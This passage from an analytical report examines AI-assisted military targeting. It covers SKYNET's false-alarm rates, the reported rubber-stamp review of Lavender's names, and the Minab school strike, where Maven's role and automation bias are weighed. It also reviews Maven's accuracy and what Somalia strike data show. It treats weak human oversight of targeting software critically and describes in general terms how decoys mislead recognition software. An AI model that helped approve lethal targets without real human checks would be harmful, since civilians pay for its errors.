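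The ACLU's copy of the slides has the most legible table of results. To calculate the number of phones wrongly flagged, we applied each false-alarm rate to all 55 million phones. "Already under surveillance" means phones the NSA was monitoring before SKYNET ranked them.

| Method | False-alarm rate when it misses half the couriers | Phones wrongly flagged | Already under surveillance, top 500 | Already under surveillance, top 100 |
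|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest, seven known phones | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 0.008% is a large improvement, but the program would still flag thousands of innocent people, assuming each phone had one owner. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, the best version would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other people, so about 1% of those flagged would be couriers. The version trained on seven phones would flag the same 50 and 99,000 others.

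These rates are also much less certain than they look. Missing half of seven phones means finding three or four, and finding four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90% (95% confidence interval). The 0.008% false-alarm rate corresponds to eight phones in a test set of 100,000. Given sampling error alone, the true number of false alarms across Pakistan could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

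The NSA also reported a "mean reciprocal rank" of about 1/10 for the version trained on seven phones. This measure averages one divided by each courier's rank, so a phone near the top counts for far more than the rest. The average would be 1/10 if one courier ranked second, another fifth, and the remaining five in the millions, so the figure does not mean that a typical courier came tenth among 55 million phones. Adding the numbers from reports worsened this measure to 1/14 but cut the false-alarm rate.

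### Ahmad Zaidan's score

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received recordings from him for broadcast. The NSA's slide lists Al Jazeera as his employer and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

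The Intercept (2015) reports that Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The slides contain no evidence for the label. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist. In one letter about a documentary Zaidan was planning, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions but not to get involved in the details of how he ran the programme. The journalist Peter Bergen, who had known Zaidan for more than a decade, said that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect.

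The software probably did not create the label. The slide shows Zaidan's number in a US watch-list database with over a million names, so the government apparently had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. If so, an analyst who saw both the score and the watch-list entry might have thought each confirmed the other. But both could have come from his contacts with al-Qaeda, which his job required.

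The classifier may have worked in a narrow sense. It looked for people who moved and used their phones like couriers, and Zaidan travelled to meet the same secretive people they did. Watching him might have led the NSA to bin Laden, who warned in 2010 that someone might be tracking journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan". A high score could therefore be a reasonable lead for finding someone else without being evidence that the phone's owner belonged to al-Qaeda.

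The NSA was encouraged that it was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones, far more than the 0.64 expected by chance. But the NSA monitored people for many reasons. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The result shows that SKYNET could find people who interested the NSA, which is a much easier task than finding couriers.

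### The statisticians' criticism and the reply

In 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that the NSA's SKYNET program might have helped to kill thousands of innocent people. They consulted Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. He said there are very few known terrorists with which to train and test a model. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also quotes his objection that the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing.

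The slides show that the analysts left out each of the seven phones in turn, which largely answers that second objection. But they separated the data by phone rather than by person, so if one courier used two of the phones, the program could have learned his habits from one and used them to find the other. The analysts also tried several methods on the same seven phones, which tends to make the best method look more accurate than it is. Couriers unknown to the team while it built the program would have made a better test, but the NSA had hardly any. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviews the wider literature on predicting terrorism and finds practical and statistical problems with classifiers of this type.

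The journalist Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian by questioning whether anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* relays his argument and considers it more likely that such analysis was one source among several for analysts and commanders. The NSA's own slides support this, since they include a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserved attention. Privacy International repeats an estimate that drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004. Even the best version of SKYNET would wrongly flag more people than that, so its output cannot simply have been a list of people to kill.

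No public evidence ties a particular strike to SKYNET. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing this program. The agency declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's results.

Treating the output as a lead protects people only if the follow-up can clear them. The slides describe analysts looking for common meeting places, searching for other phones that were there at the same time, and repeating the procedure with those phones. These steps all use more phone data. They could expose a coincidence, but they would have done little for Zaidan, because he really did meet al-Qaeda members. To clear him, an analyst would have had to ask why he met them.

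### Two accounts of Lavender

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a similar program in Gaza. The investigation, for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. All six had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets, according to the extract republished by Progressive Hub.

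By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Wolf cites reports that these characteristics included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. +972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on the program, which marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

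One officer said he and his colleagues were often a "rubber stamp". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024). The officers assumed any woman on the list was a mistake, because they knew of no female operatives. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

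This check could catch very little, because it removed only women. If the program had already learned that militants are men, nearly all the people it marked by mistake would be men, and they would all pass. Suppose instead that 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants and that half of those 100 were women. Removing the women would cut the error rate from 10% to about 5%.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told The Guardian in 2024 that it did not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. The IDF maintains this position in a longer statement, IDF (2024), which it updated in 2026. It says that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it before an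 operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for an attack.

The IDF and the officers directly contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people. Their accounts of human review may conflict less than they seem to, since the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. A 20-second glance at a name could have satisfied a rule that a human must identify the target, but not the rule that the examination be independent. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military also does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

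The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the Guardian spoke to the same sources before confirming that the software was in use, so its report is not an independent check. Testimony from six people with direct experience is still substantial evidence of how some units worked, but weaker evidence of how the whole army did. Publishing Lavender's data fields and a sample of the approval records would settle much of the dispute.

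### Wrong definition, wrong person, wrong place

The officers said the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases, a figure that reportedly came from checking a sample of its selections. The 10% must refer to the people Lavender marked, because 10% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents would be six times as many people as were on the list. If the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

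The true number could be higher. If the people checking the sample used the same intelligence files as the program, they would have repeated any mistakes in those files. A sample drawn from the highest ratings would also be weak evidence about the error rate among people just above the cutoff. The figure covers only the classifier's errors, and the process could go wrong in two other places.

Someone has to define "operative" before the classifier runs. The IDF's definition covers members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in the fighting. But Fortune reports that the data used to train Lavender also included some civil defence workers. They put out fires and pull people from rubble, and employment by Gaza's Hamas-run government does not make someone a fighter. A program trained on them would learn to mark similar people as operatives. Anyone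 who checked its selections against the same broad definition would count those people as correctly identified, so the 10% error rate would not include them.

The classifier can also mark someone who does not fit even a broad definition of a militant. The officers said it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. War may have made such errors more common, because bombing and evacuation orders drove most of Gaza's people from their homes. Frequent changes of address were then almost useless for identifying militants, but a program trained on peacetime data would keep treating them as a sign unless someone retrained it.

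Finally, the army has to find the person. According to the same investigation, a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man reached home, and the army then bombed the house. "We didn't go through them one by one," said an officer quoted by SiliconANGLE. Nobody has published how the program worked or which sensors it used. If it followed phones, a man could have lent his to a relative or left it at home. He could also have gone out between the alert and the strike. The strike would then kill his family and miss him, even if Lavender had been right about him.

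These errors add up. If the classifier were right about 90% of the people it marked and the tracking program right about 90% of their locations, and the two erred independently, the target would be a militant and at home in about 81% of strikes. Improving the classifier would not fix the tracking errors or a definition that was too broad. Even a strike on a correctly identified man could kill many civilians, because attacking men at home also endangers their families. One source said he had permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking target.

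### Membership is not imminence

Israel was already at war when it reportedly used Lavender, and the IDF's position is that members of Hamas's military wing are lawful targets because of their membership. The program therefore had to estimate who belonged to the group. A government considering pre-emptive action needs to know whether someone is about to attack. Lavender did not have to estimate that, and SKYNET looked for couriers, so neither program is evidence that software can predict an attack.

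Lavender is more informative than SKYNET about how human review changes when software produces names faster than people can examine them. If the officers' account is right, analysts who were supposed to investigate suspects ended up checking only their sex. A government that feared an attack within days would be under similar pressure to approve names quickly.

Lavender's reported accuracy would not carry over to a search for rare attackers in peacetime. If it wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million people, its false-alarm rate was about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% for the version of SKYNET trained on seven phones. Yet nine in ten of the people Lavender marked were supposedly militants, while in the example of 100 couriers only about one in 2,000 of SKYNET's flags would be right. The difference comes from the base rates. The IDF puts Hamas's strength at tens of thousands of militants in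 a small territory, and people preparing a surprise attack are far rarer in almost any population.

Plots leave less data to learn from than membership of an armed group, which can last for years and produce a long record of calls and contacts. Someone may join a plot only days before an attack. Even for couriers, whose routines are settled, the NSA had only seven phones to learn from.

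## The school strike in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US military already had this target on file, whereas SKYNET and Lavender searched for suspects whom nobody had yet identified. The United States was using AI on a large scale to plan its strikes, but people who know the case disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake.

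### The reasons for the war

When President Donald Trump announced the attack, he said the United States was acting against imminent threats from Iran's government. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called his country's strikes pre-emptive. On 2 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the supposedly imminent threat. He said the United States knew that Israel was about to attack and expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, so the United States struck first to reduce its own losses.

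Others in Washington disputed this. Pentagon officials reportedly told congressional staff that they had no intelligence that Iran planned to attack US forces first. Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center under Trump, resigned in March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Rubio's argument also depended on Israel's plans, because the Iranian attack he described was a response to an Israeli one. The two governments' broader complaints about Iran's nuclear programme and missiles mostly concerned what Iran might do later, which makes them grounds for preventive rather than pre-emptive action.

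Mistaking the school in Minab for a military target is a different error from wrongly claiming that Iran was about to attack, and either could have occurred without the other. But the reason for a war affects how much time there is to check targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished a rush to hit pre-planned targets in a war of choice from a response to an attack that leaves no time to plan. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which reports on a Bloomberg investigation, quotes her.

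### The strike and the number of deaths

The attack began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The first strikes came at 9:45 am local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). When staff at the school heard about the bombing, they began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, but several parents and a teacher put it nearer 11:20 in accounts collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian harm. The later time seems more likely because the first social media reports appeared shortly after 11:30.

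According to Bloomberg, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the damage came from accurate guided weapons, not from missiles that had strayed. The missiles therefore probably hit their intended target, and the mistake was in the intelligence about the building.

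Death toll estimates vary. The table includes figures from the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a second Human Rights Watch article, and Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, the next day | Associated Press | about 150 | not given |
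| Iranian state media, soon afterwards | Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, March | Human Rights Watch (2026) | at least 175 | not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | Airwars | 156, including a foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars' own count | Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

The figure of 182 may come from adding 14 adults to a total of 168 that already included them. Airwars has the best-supported minimum because it counts only people it could name. The prosecutor's number is also fairly credible, since Iran's government had no obvious reason to lower its own earlier figure.

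### How the old record survived

The school building had once been part of the neighbouring IRGC naval base. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reporters and experts who examined satellite images found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing. Within three days of the strike, Al Jazeera's investigators had established from public material that the school had been separate from the base for at least ten years.

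The school was connected to the IRGC. The Associated Press reports that it was one of more than 30 schools with the same name that served families close to the IRGC or other state institutions, and some of its pupils were children of officers at the base. An analyst who checked only the school's affiliations could therefore have found apparent support for the old record. Checking what the building was now used for would have corrected it.

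The main US database of potential targets is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Each target in the DIA's records has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that responsibility for the school's entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the US campaign. A former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once a building is in the database, it might go unreviewed until someone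 considers striking it.

The military knew the database had problems. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The DIA plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), but the replacement is years behind schedule.

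In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later approved the strike. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but that nobody corrected the database entry.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the school's walls and probably its playground. The images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or the people looking at them may not have recognised a school. Newer images alone might not have prevented the mistake if nobody was looking for signs of civilian use.

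It is also unclear what the planners thought they were attacking. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the list, and did not know whether officials had confused the two. Bloomberg's sources described the recorded site as an IRGC facility. These accounts could all refer to the same entry, but a wrong description of the building and a mix-up between two buildings would require different corrections.

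### Preparing a thousand targets in days

The New Indian Express, also retelling Bloomberg's findings, reported that after negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets for the first day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 instruction gives a figure of about 20 targets per vetting session, so 1,000 targets would have needed about 50 sessions at that rate. Many of the targets were already on file from decades of planning for a war with Iran, and planners added hundreds more in the final weeks. The Washington Post could not establish whether the school was one of the late additions. Three people familiar with US vetting told the newspaper that the older targets may not have received an updated review.

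*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for staff to re-verify outdated intelligence. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". Although an alert about an entry's age would not have revealed that the site was now a school, it would have shown that nobody had recently checked, which was reason enough to look again or postpone that target.

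Vetting is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it requested formal vetting is not publicly known.

The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all took part in the targeting process, and that investigators found confidence in the classification of the target as military stayed high throughout. If each reviewer relied on that classification, their checks were not independent, and the lawyers could have approved the target without making any legal error.

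Even a very accurate list is likely to contain a mistake when it is this long. If each target had a 99.9% chance of being what the database said, and errors were independent, a list of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one false target. Routine review is unlikely to catch it, because reviewers would be right to accept the record 999 times out of 1,000. Analysts searching for rare weapons sites, by contrast, have good reason to expect errors.

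Planners also had less help from civilian-harm specialists. Bloomberg's sources said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had reportedly fallen from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped the center's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

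The rules did not require a civilian-harm review, so even a full team might not have examined this site. Ten people would have had about 100 first-day targets each. Bryant also said that during his time at the Pentagon the no-strike list was well known to be out of date, so the cuts made an existing weakness worse. But a specialist looking for civilians could have found the school with an ordinary internet search, while the other reviewers apparently had no reason to look.

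### What Maven and Claude did

The Washington Post reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to the Arms Control Association, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also identified the unit best placed to attack a target and proposed a route and munitions. After a strike, the AI tools helped assess the result.

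Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, has been part of Maven since late 2024. The Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarises relevant documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The Washington Post attributes target suggestions to Maven. No published account separates Claude's contribution from that of the rest of the system, and no public evidence shows what Claude produced about Minab, if anything.

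Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration when the war began. The company would not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration called the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing Claude with other companies' models, but was reportedly still using Claude in the attack on Iran.

The software mainly made planning faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by then and more than 13,000 by 8 April. But the compound had been on file for years, and checking whether the file was still correct should have been the slowest part of planning the strike.

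Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a "deliberate target", meaning planners chose it in advance from existing intelligence. People would normally have looked at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare new and old images, but nobody has said whether they did. Under this process, software that could have detected the change is used only after a person becomes suspicious.

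### How much AI contributed to the mistake

All the detailed accounts agree that people created the false record and failed to correct it. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target lists. On 11 March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg's later account does not contradict this, since its sources said that the site entered Maven with the old classification. The site then emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven may have helped to give the site priority, but no evidence shows that it classified the school as a base on its own, and people approved the strike.

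It is harder to explain why nobody caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not include.

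Palantir may be right about the contract, and Maven may have worked as designed. Staff could still have checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. This would be a form of automation bias, in which staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir has since reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. That suggests such a check was technically possible, but it does not show that the company had promised one before the war.

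CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If commanders overrode explicit warnings that the intelligence was old, they can hardly have been misled by a lack of warnings from the software. The accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different system from Maven, or if senior commanders dismissed them while more junior staff assumed that Maven would catch any serious problem. The difference affects who was responsible, because commanders who knowingly bypass a warning have decided to accept the risk, whereas people who trust a tool too much need to understand its limits.

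Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and an internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible, but apparently nobody asked the software to make that check. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence from Maven's earlier use that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

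Semafor published Albergotti's article on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, when the main investigation had barely begun. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, including some involved in the inquiry, after investigators had finished most of their work. Bloomberg's findings on how staff used Maven therefore deserve more weight than Semafor's. But its sources were anonymous, and some may have preferred to blame software or budget cuts instead of their colleagues. Palantir has a commercial interest in its own version.

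On the present evidence, AI probably contributed to the mistake by helping a command prepare more targets than its staff could properly check in the time available, and by giving some of them false reassurance about the intelligence. The military could have made the same mistake without AI, because the outdated entry, the unread note and the ignored alerts did not depend on it. A slower process might have left more time to find the error, or it might have produced a shorter list that still included the building.

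### The first official statements

US investigators were already finding evidence that pointed to US forces when officials gave their first explanations. Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, Hürriyet Daily News reports. On 9 March he suggested that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk at the school, calling the missile "very generic". Iran has no Tomahawks, and apart from the United States, only a few US allies do.

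Hegseth told the television programme *60 Minutes* on 8 March that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". Two days later he accused Iran of firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When The Washington Post asked for evidence, his office referred the newspaper to his remarks.

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US inquiry had found American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN's sources said that within a week of the attack the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and that these also indicated US responsibility. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours. The cautious statements could reflect an unfinished investigation, but the suggestion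 that Iran was responsible conflicted with the evidence the military already had.

In May Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack "correlated with a US strike". He did not accept responsibility and said the school was on an active IRGC base. In late June Trump said, "I don't think it was us", and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. In July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be "AI generated".

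### The withheld report

Cooper appointed an officer from outside Central Command to investigate. The officer submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many people. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay, but officials later told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

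As of early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of a battle damage assessment for Minab, a step that CNN's sources called standard. In this stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence about a strike. The official said the outside investigation was meant to replace it, because the case needed people unconnected with the agencies involved. This is a fair point, since the DIA would have been assessing a failure in a database that it oversees. One of CNN's sources answered that the two reviews could have run at the same time.

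The sources suspected that senior leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Central Command also restricted access to the interviews from the Minab investigation to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still attacking Iran could not use them to learn how to avoid a similar mistake.

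More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March asking what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon would not answer publicly during the investigation. On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October.

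By then, Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the deadline does not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

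On 22 November, nearly three weeks after the election, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike remained unstated. It also reported that the Pentagon had refused requests from the Democratic senator Chris Murphy and the Republican senator Joni Ernst to visit military bases. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the handling of the war when they take control of both houses of Congress in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. They could then issue subpoenas, which they could not do as a minority in 2026.

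### The effect on US credibility

The U.S. military took 19 days to admit that it had killed civilians by mistake in the 2021 Kabul strike. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, it had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Minab was harder to investigate, because Americans could not visit the site and the errors went back further. But the military admitted the Kabul mistake before the Air Force's Inspector General had finished his review, so it can acknowledge a mistake before it knows every cause.

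Without a detailed US account, Iran's government told most of the story. It had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for speaking to them. Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' families and surviving children for propaganda. Iran's negotiators with the United States called their team "Minab 168", and Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the same number, although Minab's prosecutor had already reduced the official death toll to 156. A detailed US account would have made such claims easier to correct, but only if people trusted the United States, which had fired the missiles.

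In March, eight UN experts called for an independent investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and elsewhere the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and no court has ruled on the case.

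It is too early to say how much Minab alone has damaged trust in the United States. Many people abroad opposed the war for other reasons, including the disputed claim of imminence. In November, according to 72news.ru, Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes. The choice of targets would again depend on US intelligence records. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the military has corrected the failures that led it to attack a school.

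## Tests of target-recognition software and of the people who check it

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. How far to rely on such software depends on how often it is right and how often reviewers catch its errors. Most of the public evidence comes from tests on pictures and from simulations. The main figures from a real campaign come from Somalia.

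### Maven's accuracy

Press reports in 2024 said that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The reports did not include a test protocol, so outsiders cannot tell how many images the test used, what they showed or how many false alarms Maven raised. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, notes that for years reporters have been unable to use freedom of information requests on the project.

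The 60% is probably the share of real objects that Maven found and named correctly, not the share of its detections that were right. Manson reports that more than half of its early detections were wrong. If a program found 60 of 100 tanks and more than half its detections were wrong, it would also mark more than 60 other things as tanks.

Software can help an analyst even when it is less accurate than the analyst. If their misses were independent, an analyst who finds 84% of tanks and a program that finds 60% would together find about 94%. During one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because snow and fog hide objects from both people and software, and the analyst also has to dismiss the program's false detections.

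These figures are for software from 2024 or earlier, and the newer public figures are mostly about speed. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* cites an estimate that 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Neither comparison includes the share of targets that Maven identified correctly.

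### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

A recognition program learns whatever distinguishes the labelled objects in its training pictures, including accidental features such as the colour of the ground. If all the tanks in those pictures stood on sand, the program may miss a tank in a snowy wood. Engineers can retrain it, but they first need pictures of tanks in snowy woods.

Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In new terrain with uncertain conditions, their detection accuracy was below 30% and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Even in Somalia, when the Maven team brought its algorithms at the end of 2017, special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later found that the software could sometimes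 help.

A government considering its first strike on a country will probably have less training footage from that country than from places where it has fought for years. Its target-recognition software may therefore be least reliable when a mistake could start a war. The software's confidence scores would not necessarily show this, because engineers calibrate them on images like those used in training.

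An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. Camouflage can make a program miss a real weapon by hiding the features used to recognize it, and a decoy such as an inflatable tank can cause a false detection by displaying those features. Someone who knows how a particular program works may be able to paint a vehicle with a pattern that misleads the software but not a person.

Taking more pictures can correct an error caused by bad light, but a good decoy will fool the same program every time, and probably a second program trained on similar pictures. A heat sensor is a better check because an inflatable tank has no warm engine, though a careful opponent might add a heater. No test can include tricks that opponents haven't invented yet.

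Analysts who expect deception can mistake missing evidence for a sign of concealment, as those who studied Iraq's supposed mobile weapons plants did.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached the US base at Baledogle in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026 Shabibi used Airwars records to compare the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Airwars builds these records from official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and released military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). The strike and death counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

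| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

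The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The shares in the table amount to about 9 of 64 strikes before Maven and at least 31 of 153 after it. With so few strikes, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump's administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more extensively.

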